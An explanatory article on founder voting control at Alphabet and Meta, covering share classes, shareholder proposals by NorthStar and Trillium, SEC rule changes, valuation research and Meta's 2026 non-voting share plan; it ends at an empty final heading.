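# Trillium Asset Management and the dispute over founder voting control at Alphabet and Meta

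## Who holds the votes, and who asked for one vote per share

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, are public companies whose shares anyone can buy. Their founders nevertheless decide the shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about 53% of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% at Meta, while in each case they own less than a fifth of the company. A dual-class structure makes this possible: some shares carry more votes than others. (Alphabet has a third class with no votes at all, but the name covers its arrangement too.)

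For about twenty years, some investors have asked for one vote per share. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, because shareholders who want a report on AI or closer oversight of it must put their requests to a vote that the founders control. The investment firm NorthStar Asset Management leads the proposals for equal votes. Trillium Asset Management, a separate investment firm, has opposed founder control through other proposals, including one for an independent chair at Facebook.

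### The share classes

At both Alphabet and Meta, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes, and Meta announced a non-voting Class C in October 2026. Insiders hold nearly all the Class B stock.

Each company reports the exact holdings in its proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. The figures below come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The ownership percentages are the founders' shares divided by all Class A and Class B shares.

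| | Alphabet, 6 April 2026 | Meta, 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares (one vote each) | 5.82 billion | 2.20 billion |
| Class B shares (ten votes each) | 836 million | 342 million |
| Founders' portion of Class B | 89.5% | 99.8% |
| Founders' voting power | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| Founders' portion of Class A and B combined | 11.2% | 13.5% |

Page has 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin has 25.3%, so they control the company only if they vote together. Zuckerberg controls Meta with his own votes.

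The 11.2% for Alphabet is a portion of the voting stock rather than of the company's value, because Alphabet leaves Class C out of its ownership table. In *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote, put the founders' economic stake at under 20% at both companies. The firm said Page and Brin held 52.9% of Alphabet's votes at the time of the June meeting.

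Alphabet pays employees and directors partly in Class C stock, and in 2026 its board asked shareholders to approve another 200 million Class C shares for the employee plan. Issuing these shares dilutes existing shareholders' claims on the company's value but does not change their voting power.

The ten-to-one ratio also fixes how small a founder's stake can get before control slips. Suppose one person owns all the Class B shares and nothing else, and let *b* be Class B's fraction of the voting shares. That person's voting power is then

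10*b* / (1 + 9*b*),

which passes one half as soon as *b* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. Meta's Class B is 13.5% of its shares. Zuckerberg could therefore part with nearly a third of his Class B stock and still outvote everybody else, provided the shares he gave up became ordinary Class A shares.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Most shareholders vote by proxy, on a ballot that arrives weeks before the meeting, so an investor who wants a vote on a proposal needs to get it onto that ballot. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires a public company to include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials if the sponsor meets the rule's eligibility and procedural requirements and none of the listed grounds for exclusion applies (Congressional Research Service, *The Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2026). The board can print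 a reply and recommend a vote against it. A company that wants to leave a proposal out must notify the SEC.

The proposals are advisory because state law leaves the running of a corporation to its directors. Rule 14a-8(i)(1) lets a company exclude a proposal on a subject that is improper for shareholder action under state law. A proposal that orders the board to act can be excluded on this ground unless the sponsor rewords it as a request or recommendation, according to a Bloomberg BNA guide to the rule (2018). Lawyers call the reworded kind "precatory". Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials, defines a precatory resolution as one that asks the board to do something without legally compelling it.

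Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal would send the SEC's staff a "no-action request", and the staff would say whether they agreed that it could. On 17 November 2025 the staff stopped doing this for the season then under way, except for requests under Rule 14a-8(i)(1). A company could still get a letter on any other ground, but only by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff would accept that declaration. No company sent a request under the exception all season, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). In that statement, dated 14 August 2026, the staff ended their responses altogether until further notice. Companies must still file a notice when they exclude a proposal.

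Disputes over excluded shareholder proposals have begun to move to the courts. Jones Day counted five lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous fifty years (*Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process*, 2026). Alphabet and Meta made little use of their new freedom to exclude proposals. Glass Lewis found that Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in 2026, the same as the year before, and that Meta filed none, down from two. Amazon filed seven, and none of those proposals went to a vote. The one-vote-per-share proposal was on the 2026 ballots of both Alphabet and Meta.

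Shareholders may not have a federal right to put a proposal in a company's proxy statement in 2027. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which provides that right. In the fact sheet for *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency in the Securities Exchange Act, and that a federal rule has held back the development of state law and private arrangements. If the rule is abolished, whether a company has to print a shareholder's proposal would depend on state law and the company's governing documents.

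A companion change would let management use the proxies it holds to vote on proposals that the company left off its ballot but a shareholder raises at the meeting. Shareholders could opt out. If the company left the equal-votes proposal off its ballot and a shareholder raised it at the meeting, management could vote against it with the shares of outsiders who had expressed no view.

James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate who opposes the change, wrote in *Lobby Day* on 1 December that comments had closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before the 2027 season (McRitchie, 2026). He also objects that the SEC estimated the savings at about $39.6 million a year but assigned no dollar value to any benefit of the rule.

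### The recapitalization proposal and its filers

A request to equalise votes is usually called a recapitalization proposal. The sponsors of the 2026 proposal at Alphabet asked the board to "take all practicable steps in its control" to adopt a plan giving all outstanding stock one vote per share. They recommended phasing out unequal voting over seven years, or another period the board could justify, and said they did not intend to limit the board's discretion under applicable laws and existing contracts. The Meta proposal is almost the same but refers to eliminating the "disproportionate rights of Class B shareholders". The seven-year period follows a recommendation by the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders.

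The phrase "all outstanding stock" covers more at Alphabet than at Meta. Read literally, it would cut each Class B share from ten votes to one and give a vote to each Class C share, which has none today. In their supporting statement, the sponsors complain that employees who receive Class C stock cannot hold executives to account, which supports the literal reading.

A pension fund brought a forerunner of the present request to Google in 2006, two years after the company first sold shares to the public, and the request has since become a regular item at Alphabet and Meta. The PRI, a network of responsible investors, has an earlier Meta version in its resolution database, titled *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. That version refers to a vote in 2024, while the 2026 texts refer to votes at both companies in 2025.

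NorthStar leads these proposals through its own pension plan, the NorthStar Asset Management, Inc. Funded Pension Plan. At Alphabet in 2026, the plan was lead filer, the investor who submits a proposal and answers for it, and Mercy Investment Services was co-filer. Meta named the plan as the only proponent. NorthStar Asset Management (2026) also wrote to Meta's shareholders asking them to vote for the proposal at the 27 May meeting.

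Trillium's name does not appear on either filing. The Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund did lead a separate proposal on Alphabet's 2026 ballot for a report on how the company will meet its climate commitments while AI increases its energy demand.

### What a winning vote would do

If the proposal won a majority, the board would have a formal request from its shareholders, which it could act on, negotiate over or decline. The vote itself would not change the number of votes each share carries.

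Even if the board wanted to equalise the votes, it could not do so alone. The number of votes per share is set in a company's charter (formally, its certificate of incorporation), and both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under Section 242 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the directors must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote, and the amendment ordinarily needs a majority of all the votes that could be cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

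Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of all possible votes at Meta, so he can defeat a one-vote-per-share amendment even if every other shareholder votes for it, which would give it 39.2%. He can also elect the directors who would have to propose the amendment. Page and Brin have the same power at Alphabet as long as they act together.

Equal voting may also need separate approval from Class B holders. Section 242 gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would worsen its powers or special rights, and a cut from ten votes per share to one seems clearly to do that. Alphabet says that Class A and Class B vote together "except as may otherwise be required by law", which allows for a separate vote. Zuckerberg would cast nearly all the Class B votes at Meta. At Alphabet, Page holds 46.5% of Class B and Brin 42.9%, so if they disagreed on equal votes, the other Class B holders would decide the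 outcome, assuming the ordinary majority threshold applies.

As long as the founders hold a majority of all votes and vote the same way, the separate Class B vote makes no difference, because they can already block an amendment in the general vote. If their combined voting power fell below half, the Class B vote would matter, because outside shareholders could win the general vote and still lose that one.

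A founder can also give up the extra votes without any of this. At Alphabet, a Class B holder can convert to Class A at any time, share for share, by written notice. So the obstacle to equal votes is the founders' unwillingness, which the legal rules mostly protect. The advisory proposal faces the same obstacle. At Meta it cannot pass unless Zuckerberg votes for it or leaves many of his votes uncast, and at Alphabet at least one of the two founders would have to stop opposing it.

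### Counting without the founders

Since the result is settled in advance, campaigners look at a different number. Reported support is the percentage of all votes cast that went in favour, founders included. Outside support is an estimate of the same percentage after taking the insiders out:

outside support = (votes for − insiders' votes for) / (all votes cast − insiders' votes cast).

If the founder casts 65 of 100 votes against a proposal and other shareholders cast 20 of the remaining 35 in favour, reported support is 20%, a heavy defeat. Excluding the founder's votes, support is 20/35, or 57%.

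Glass Lewis reported that proposals for one vote per share received 26.5% support at Meta in 2026 and 31.2% at Alphabet, and concluded that a majority of independent shareholders had voted in favour at both. Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes at Meta, leaving 39.2% with other shareholders. If he voted all his shares against and every other share was voted, outside support was 26.5/39.2, or 68%. Some outsiders do not vote, which raises his share of the votes cast and puts the estimate above 68%.

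Estimates of outside support can vary considerably depending on who is counted as an insider. In the 2026 Alphabet proposal, NorthStar claimed 98% outside support for the year before, and explained in a footnote that it had excluded all Class B votes. But Page and Brin do not own all of Class B. On the April 2026 share counts, the whole class carries 58.9% of Alphabet's votes and the two founders carry 52.7%. If reported support were 30%, with every share voting and everyone excluded from the count voting against, outside support would be 63% excluding only the founders and 73% excluding all of Class B.

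Estimates would be unnecessary if the companies published the vote count for each share class. The Treasurer of Illinois, as lead filer, and a Schroder fund asked Meta to do this in 2026. Meta's board replied that its existing disclosures were enough and that other companies with several share classes do not commonly publish such figures.

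## The investors' case against founder control, and Trillium's campaigns

Investors who want equal votes first point to who supplies the capital. In the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2022 Alphabet Shareholder Proposals*, NorthStar's chief executive, Julie Goodridge, argued that ordinary shareholders own the bulk of Alphabet's value but have "no effective way to oppose a problematic board member" or to stop a new class of stock that would dilute their shares. She estimated that up to 90% of outside shareholders had backed equal votes in 2021.

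At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose and supervise the chief executive. A chief executive who holds most of the votes picks his own supervisors and bears little of the cost if they supervise him badly. Around 2019, Zuckerberg had about 58% of Facebook's votes and 13% of its economic value, so other shareholders stood to lose 87 cents of every dollar a bad decision cost the company.

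Facebook's 2018 director election is weaker evidence for this than campaigners suggested. About 547 million votes went against Zuckerberg's reappointment, out of roughly 2 billion Class A votes at the meeting, according to the news site MyJoyOnline, and he won with 86% of all votes. The votes against him equaled only a little over a quarter of the Class A votes, so outside shareholders would have re-elected him anyway. Morningstar's *How Facebook silences its investors* gives a better example. A shareholder asked Facebook's board to assess whether new privacy tools, such as end-to-end encryption, would increase child sexual exploitation. The request received 17% of all votes, but 56% when the Class B shares are excluded.

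Index funds have to hold whatever is in the index, so they cannot sell a company's shares because they dislike founder control, as its defenders usually say investors can. Morningstar found that index-tracking strategies held roughly 18% of Facebook's stock worldwide, and that six of the company's ten largest mutual fund holders in the United States were index funds. Few of the savers who choose index funds do so with Facebook's voting structure in mind.

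The Council of Institutional Investors considers a single share class best, but would accept unequal voting rights for up to seven years, which would give founders some time. Jackie Cook, Morningstar's director of stewardship research, presented that compromise as a response to the claim that young companies need protection from short-term earnings pressure. Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so a seven-year limit would have ended their dual-class structures in 2011 and 2019.

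Glass Lewis regards the share structures at both companies as departures from best practice. *Voting Policies* (2025), a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that under its 2025 policy Glass Lewis might oppose individual directors if their board created share classes with unequal votes, and would generally oppose a new class of stock. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the other large proxy adviser, went further and generally opposed individual directors at any company whose common stock had unequal votes.

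Equal votes alone would not have given Facebook's shareholders an easy way to replace the board. Morningstar reported that other provisions would take effect if Class B's voting power fell below 50%: directors would no longer all face election every year, and shareholders could remove them only for cause and could no longer act by written consent outside a meeting. A plan for one vote per share would also have to deal with those provisions, or outsiders would gain a majority of the votes but find the directors harder to remove.

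### Trillium at Facebook

Trillium, a Boston firm that invests for individuals, foundations and religious institutions, also objected to concentrated power but proposed different remedies. It wanted Facebook's board to supervise Zuckerberg more closely while he kept his votes.

Four members of the consumer group SumOfUs used their own shares to file the first independent-chair proposal in this dispute, in 2017, according to Scroll.in's *Facebook shareholders seek to replace Mark Zuckerberg with independent board chairperson*. SumOfUs' *Consumer Group Rallies Facebook Shareholders, Investment Funds to Oppose Election of Zuckerberg* (2018) also refers to "our 2017 shareholder proposal". Mother Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg Has Veto Power Over All of Facebook* gives a different account, in which a group of major institutional investors filed the proposal and Trillium "was involved". Trillium later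 called it only "a similar proposal", in a filing that As You Sow's *Facebook* (2018) reproduces. Trillium would be unlikely to describe its own proposal that way, so it probably supported the 2017 proposal at most. Facebook rejected the proposal, saying the change would "cause uncertainty, confusion, and inefficiency". By Trillium's count, 51% of non-insider votes favoured it.

In October 2017 Trillium filed its own proposal for Facebook's 2018 meeting, asking the board to report on the merits of a separate risk oversight committee. The proposal, preserved in As You Sow's *Facebook* (2018) tracker, listed Russian interference in US elections, censorship in Myanmar and India, tools that let advertisers target users with offensive terms, and several other controversies. Trillium argued that Facebook dealt with each one separately and lacked a strategic approach to risk. Jonas Kron, who led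 Trillium's shareholder advocacy, called this a "constant, reactive, whack-a-mole approach" in Trillium Asset Management's *Barron's Covers Shareholder Proposal Filed at Facebook* (2018).

Facebook already assigned major risks to its audit committee, but Trillium dismissed the wording of that committee's charter as boilerplate. ISS recommended voting for the proposal to create a new committee, which reportedly received 11.6% support overall and, according to MyJoyOnline, more than a third of the Class A votes. At the same meeting, 63% of ordinary shareholders' votes supported a proposal to end Class B's extra rights. Many outside shareholders evidently objected to Zuckerberg's control but did not want a new committee.

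Trillium then filed a proposal for an independent chair at Facebook in June 2018. That October, the treasurers of Illinois, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania and the New York City comptroller joined as co-filers. Meyer (2018), in *Why Facebook's Activist Investors Have No Chance of Ousting Mark Zuckerberg*, put Trillium's stake at $11 million. More public funds and several religious orders had joined by the vote in May 2019.

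The proposal asked Facebook to adopt a policy of having an independent board chair whenever possible. Zuckerberg had been both chair and chief executive since 2012. In Proxy Preview's *Scandal Plagued Facebook Needs Independent Board Chair*, Kron wrote that holding both roles and 60% of the votes made Zuckerberg "accountable only to himself". He argued that an independent chair could monitor management without that conflict.

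An independent chair would only partly address the investors' complaint. A chair can set the board's agenda and press the chief executive for answers, but Zuckerberg would still have elected the chair and could have replaced them. Joe Torsella, Pennsylvania's treasurer and a co-filer, said after the vote that without changes to the voting structure, "shareholders will never get the oversight for which they have voted."

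### The 2019 count

Facebook's published result was a defeat for the proposal. In Trillium Asset Management's *Dramatic 68% vote for Independent Board Chair Strengthens Investors' Call for Change* (2019), the firm and the state treasurers worked out how the other shareholders had voted. They attributed 4,010,720,956 votes to Zuckerberg and other insiders and removed them. That left 1,674,842,339 votes, of which 1,139,241,589 were in favour:

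outside support = 1,139,241,589 / 1,674,842,339 = 68%.

Adding the insiders' votes back to the total gives the reported figure:

reported support = 1,139,241,589 / (1,674,842,339 + 4,010,720,956) = 20%.

The insiders cast about 71% of the votes at the meeting, so the proposal would have received about 29% even if every other voting shareholder had backed it.

The 68% figure is based on the assumption that every insider voted against the proposal. If some voted in favour, outside support was lower, but it would have fallen below half only if insiders had cast more than 300 million votes for the proposal. The figure also excludes abstentions and broker non-votes, which are shares whose owners gave their broker no instruction, so it measures support only among outsiders who voted for or against.

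Trillium filed again for the 2020 meeting, complaining that the board had not acted on the vote. As You Sow's *Facebook* (2019) tracker puts support at 19.5%. The next proposal was almost identical in wording, and its sponsors estimated that 63% of independent shareholders had backed the 2020 version. PRI's *Independent Board Chair at FACEBOOK, INC* puts support for that next proposal at 16.09% and does not identify the sponsor.

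By 2021 Trillium had sold its Facebook shares, a holding once worth $12.8 million. Kron told Morningstar that it sold partly because Zuckerberg and his voting bloc had been "resolutely opposed to any meaningful governance reforms." He added that Zuckerberg had repeatedly apologised for the company's failures and promised to fix them, but had not done so. Trillium could sell because it picks its own stocks. After selling, it could no longer file proposals at Facebook, because only shareholders can do so.

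### Trillium at Alphabet

In its Facebook proposals, Trillium cited Alphabet as a better example because Alphabet separates the roles of chair and chief executive. At Alphabet, Trillium has asked for disclosure and for oversight of particular risks, and the founders' voting power has played almost no part in its arguments.

In 2021 Trillium Asset Management asked Alphabet's board to oversee an outside review of whether the company's whistleblower policies protect human rights, and to publish a report. Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders on corporate accountability, helped organise the proposal. The main example in Trillium's *Alphabet* (2021) is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical Artificial Intelligence team and was researching the risks of technology, including Google's own. Google fired her in December 2020, and thousands of employees signed an open letter in protest.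 Trillium argued that poor protection for employees who raise ethical concerns could damage morale and users' trust.

The board had rejected a similar proposal in 2020, saying its policies were adequate. Kron responded to The Verge that "the proof is in the pudding", since the dismissal and continuing employee protests had followed that assurance. Hasnain quotes the remark in *Alphabet shareholder pushes Google for better whistleblower protections*.

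In 2022, Trillium was the lead proponent of a proposal on algorithm disclosures at Alphabet. IR Impact's *Investors call on Google bosses to be more transparent on AI* covers a later presentation of the request, probably in 2023, since the undated article calls Neal Mohan the chief executive of YouTube, a job he took that February. Trillium, acting for a John Hancock fund, asked for more quantitative and qualitative information on Alphabet's algorithmic systems than the company already published. Kron told the meeting that a "steady stream of voices" from former employees warning about AI should worry investors. The board replied that it had to balance transparency against protecting users and their privacy, and that the extra disclosure would not be meaningful to shareholders and could do harm.

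In the 2024 proposal, Trillium and its co-filer, Mercy Investment Services, asked Alphabet to amend the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee. The change would make the committee explicitly responsible for overseeing AI and for ensuring that management carried out the company's AI Principles, its published commitments on the technology. The committee already oversaw data privacy, security and human rights, and Microsoft had included responsible AI in one of its committee charters.

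Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), a letter urging other shareholders to vote in favour, argued that competition was pushing Alphabet to release products too early. It cited the failure of the Gemini image generator that year, which chief executive Sundar Pichai had called "completely unacceptable". Alphabet's board answered that its existing processes were enough. Trillium complained that the reply lacked specifics and did not mention that Google was restructuring its internal AI ethics team.

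Since then Trillium has asked about energy. Alphabet's goals for 2030 are to halve its emissions from 2019 levels and to run on carbon-free electricity around the clock. By 2023 its emissions had risen 48%, which the company attributed mainly to its data centers. The 2025 proposal requested more information on whether and how Alphabet would meet its goals. Alphabet replied that it was already open about the difficulties and that a separate report would be "duplicative and inefficient". Trillium answered in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2025) that it did not need a separate report and that Alphabet could put the information in its existing ones.

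By the end of 2024 the rise in emissions had reached 51%. Trillium suggested that the report it requested in 2026 include a contingency plan, a stress test of Alphabet's strategies, a projected path for emissions to 2030 and an estimate of how much carbon the company would have to remove. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)(1)* (2026), Trillium called it "wholly implausible" that Alphabet did not know its path toward the targets. It also argued that investors who own a little of everything cannot diversify away from climate damage to the whole economy. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Amazon and Meta faced similar proposals and that all three companies told shareholders they already made relevant climate disclosures.

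### Does Trillium blame founder control?

In its 2020 proposal at Facebook, Trillium wrote that Zuckerberg's dual-class shares left the board "with only a limited ability to check" his power. Kron gave the voting bloc's resistance as a reason for selling.

Trillium has not made that argument at Alphabet. It did not discuss Page and Brin's votes in its 2024, 2025 or 2026 letters to shareholders. In 2024 it suggested instead that the board might be resisting because directors feared legal liability if the charter named AI as their responsibility. It also hoped that a clearer charter would help shareholders hold directors responsible through "proxy votes, engagement, and litigation". Founder control makes proxy votes largely ineffective, so Trillium could naturally have raised the share structure there, but it did not.

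After the 2026 meeting, Trillium noted in its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Advocacy Impact Report* (2026) that Alphabet's executives and founders can vote down proposals they dislike. It estimated independent support for its climate proposal at 19.6%, compared with the reported 7.4%. The founders' votes therefore explain why the reported figure is so low, but not why the proposal lost, since by Trillium's own estimate about four in five independent votes did not support it.

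Founder control could still weaken Trillium's negotiating position before a vote. At the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, a Trillium proposal on emissions received 30.4% of the vote in 2025. When BJ's planned to leave the 2026 version off its ballot, Trillium prepared to solicit shareholders' votes independently and to add four governance proposals. BJ's restored the proposal and then, the day before the meeting, agreed to publish an emissions strategy in return for Trillium withdrawing it. The risk of losing a vote gives directors a reason to settle, and that risk is smaller for Alphabet's directors as long as the founders vote with them.

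## The case for founder control, and Meta's non-voting shares

The boards of Alphabet and Meta defend unequal votes mainly by arguing that they let management plan further ahead than stock market pressure would allow. Alphabet's board told shareholders in 2026 that the structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and helps the company pursue large projects, such as AI. Meta's directors wrote in the *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) that the structure lets the company focus on its mission and long-term success.

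Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made this argument before the company went public. In Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, they warned that the standard structure of public ownership might jeopardize the company's independence. They returned to the subject in 2012, when they proposed non-voting stock, and cited Android as evidence. They wrote that Google needed over three years to ship its first Android handset and another three before the system "truly reached critical mass" (reprinted in Associated Press, 2012).

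The Council of Institutional Investors accepts unequal votes for up to seven years, which would have covered those six years. But a founder who expected to lose control in year seven might not start a six-year project in year three.

The law professors Goshen and Hamdani (2016) turned the founders' argument into a theory in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They argue that entrepreneurs want control so that they can pursue their vision as they see fit. They define a vision as any strategy that the entrepreneur "genuinely believes will produce an above-market rate of return". Outside investors may not share that belief, and with enough votes they could stop a project before it had a chance to succeed. On this view, founders keep control mainly to make the company more valuable, rather than to take more of its value for themselves. Goshen and Hamdani add that if the vision succeeds,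 all investors gain in proportion to their shares.

The definition requires the founder to be sincere, but a sincere founder can still be wrong. Meta's virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, has lost more than $80 billion since 2020, including about $19 billion in 2025, according to NorthStar Asset Management's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Opposition Statement* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, so the other shareholders bore roughly $70 billion of that total. NorthStar says Meta turned away from virtual reality only in March 2026.

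NorthStar's other examples are weaker. It cites a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025, when investors were alarmed by its AI spending, but concedes that the shares were still up more than 18% over the past year. A founder who keeps investing through such a fall is doing what the boards say the structure is for. NorthStar also cites two verdicts against Meta in March 2026 over harm to young users, one for $375 million. Those were serious failures, but companies whose shares carry equal votes also lose lawsuits, and NorthStar does not compare Meta with them.

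### The price buyers paid

Defenders of founder control can also say that nobody had to buy the shares. According to Fortune (2014), Page and Brin made clear in 2004 that investors could buy into Google but would not have a voice. If buyers expect founder control to cost them money, they will pay less at the offering, and the existing owners bear the discount. Google's offering went well, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes it as the market's validation of dual-class stock for other entrepreneurs.

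This argument is strongest for the terms that existed when an investor bought. Google added its non-voting class eight years after the offering. Shareholders approved it in 2012, but the sponsors of the 2026 equal-votes proposal at Alphabet say it passed mainly because of the insiders' ten-vote shares and that other shareholders opposed it. A buyer in 2004 could have factored the ten-vote shares into the price, but would have found it much harder to factor in a future class with no votes.

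A defender could answer that anyone who buys into a controlled company accepts whatever the controller can lawfully vote through. Goshen and Hamdani do not go that far. Their article covers "midstream changes", which alter the terms after investors have bought, in its discussion of minority shareholders' rights. The price argument is also weak for index funds, which cannot choose their holdings.

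### Founder control as companies age

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, accept that founder control may be valuable when a company first sells shares, but they object to control that never expires. As markets and technology change, the founder's insight tends to become less useful, and the harm from being unable to replace the founder tends to grow.

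Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders may keep control after it has stopped being useful. If equal votes would make Meta worth $100 million more, Zuckerberg would gain about $13 million of that but lose his control. He would refuse the change if he valued control more than that gain, even though his refusal would leave shareholders as a group worse off. A founder's decision to keep the extra votes is therefore poor evidence that those votes benefit the company. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset, a date on which the extra votes expire unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

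Studies of company valuations give this some support. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class companies between 1980 and 2015. The dual-class companies had higher valuations on average when they went public, but the premium faded and became a discount after roughly six to nine years. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, examined 157 dual-class offerings. Seven or more years after the offering, companies without a sunset traded at a significant discount to those with one.

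Alphabet and Meta are well past the age at which the average premium disappears, but the average is weak evidence about two of the most successful companies in the sample period. Companies that adopt dual-class stock also differ from those that do not, and matching them by industry or size removes only some of the difference.

In 2018 the index provider MSCI found that stocks with unequal voting rights had outperformed the market between November 2007 and August 2017. This counts against the idea that investors in these companies have generally done badly. It does not directly contradict the valuation studies, because a stock can trade at a discount and still produce high returns.

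Meta's board told shareholders in 2026 that "various studies" had found no harm to performance from multi-class structures. It did not name them, so shareholders could not check whether the studies covered companies as old as Meta.

### What founder control means for AI

Alphabet's board presents AI as an investment that founder control made easier, and there is some evidence that the investment has gone well. The SOC Investment Group, which sponsored a 2026 proposal at Alphabet on immigration policy, wrote that the company's 2025 capital spending could reach $93 billion, nearly double the year before. It called the investments "highly successful" and said that Google's latest AI model and chip had raised the share price. But if investors were this pleased with the spending, Alphabet had little need for founder control to protect it from them.

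Founder control could also protect caution. A founder with a secure majority of votes could delay a product or pay for more safety work while competitors went ahead, and other shareholders could not remove him for it. Neither board made this argument in 2026. Alphabet's board praised the structure for allowing "calculated risks", and Meta's board did not mention AI in its reply to the proposal for equal votes. Trillium complained in 2024 that competition had pushed Alphabet into releasing AI products too early, but Page and Brin had enough votes to resist that pressure.

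The same security protects a founder who is making a mistake. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder-CEO may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that increases the founder's personal impact but exposes the company to excessive risk. In July 2026 a committee of Meta's board called it "crucial" that Zuckerberg stay close to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI unit, according to a company filing cited in Gioino's *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (2026). If his plans for AI are wrong, the directors have the authority to stop him, but he can replace them.

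### Meta's Class C plan

Meta announced on 21 October 2026 that it would create a Class C stock with no votes and give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they already held. Gerut (2026) wrote in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that the new stock was meant to let Meta issue shares without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power and let Zuckerberg sell shares without giving up votes.

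The cost of AI made it harder for Meta to protect Zuckerberg's voting control. His percentage of the votes falls whenever Meta issues Class A shares to pay employees, buy companies or raise money. For years Meta offset this by buying back its own shares, which helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. But the company also wanted that cash for AI, and it had bought back nothing for four quarters. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

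These figures explain why Meta might want to sell stock, but not why the stock should have no votes. Gerut, citing the filing, reported that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before Zuckerberg lost his majority. That is about five times the $135 billion to $140 billion that Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. The committee that negotiated with him found that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control".

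Zuckerberg also had a more urgent personal reason, since he would lose votes at Meta if he sold stock to pay a proposed California tax. Californians were due to vote on 3 November on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' net worth, and Fortune put his potential bill at $12 billion. His Class B shares turn into one-vote Class A shares when he sells them.

The tax would have reduced Zuckerberg's voting power only slightly. If his wealth were entirely in Meta stock, a 5% tax would require him to sell about 17 million of his 342 million Class B shares. On the April 2026 share counts, his voting power would fall from 60.8% to about 59.4%. He would have to sell more shares to cover income tax on the sale, but even selling twice as many would leave him with about 58%. According to the California Secretary of State, taxpayers could also have spread the payments over five years.

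### From twenty shares to one

The committee members were directors Robert Kimmitt, Tony Xu and Charles Songhurst. In August, Zuckerberg asked them for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, according to the complaint summarised in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). The committee called this "excessive".

The effect of such a request is easy to calculate. If a company gives out *n* non-voting shares for each existing share, and all its shares then trade at the same price, a founder can sell every non-voting share and keep all his votes while holding only

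1 / (*n* + 1)

of his original stake. With *n* = 20, Zuckerberg could have gone from owning 13.4% of Meta to owning about 0.6% and still cast 60.6% of the votes, unless the terms limited his sales.

The committee offered a dividend of non-voting stock that Meta would pay only if Proposition 40 passed and Zuckerberg owed the tax. Gioino reported that Zuckerberg wanted something broader because he did not want to negotiate again if other places proposed similar taxes. On 26 August Zuckerberg questioned why the committee should care about the ratio between his votes and his ownership. On 6 September he told the committee that he would need to start moving his residence out of California by mid-September. At one point the committee discussed resigning.

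The final terms gave Zuckerberg less than he first asked for. He can sell 20% of his Class C shares immediately and for any reason. He can sell the other 80% only if he sells or converts an equal number of voting shares, a restriction Meta calls "stapling". He also agreed to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, with some exceptions.

Stapling removes most of the benefit to Zuckerberg. After the dividend, one Class B share and one Class C share together represent what one Class B share did before, so he loses as many votes by selling the pair as he would have by selling one old share. He gains from the 20% of his Class C shares that are unrestricted, which make up 10% of his whole stake. The plaintiffs value these shares at about $23.8 billion, or roughly twice the estimated tax bill.

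Meta's board had described Kimmitt, its lead independent director, as an "appropriate counterbalance" to Zuckerberg. The negotiation partly supports that description, since the committee rejected Zuckerberg's first demand and obtained real limits. But he still got more than the tax required, and Meta's ability to issue non-voting stock will let the gap between his votes and his ownership keep growing.

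### The 2016 plan and the lawsuits

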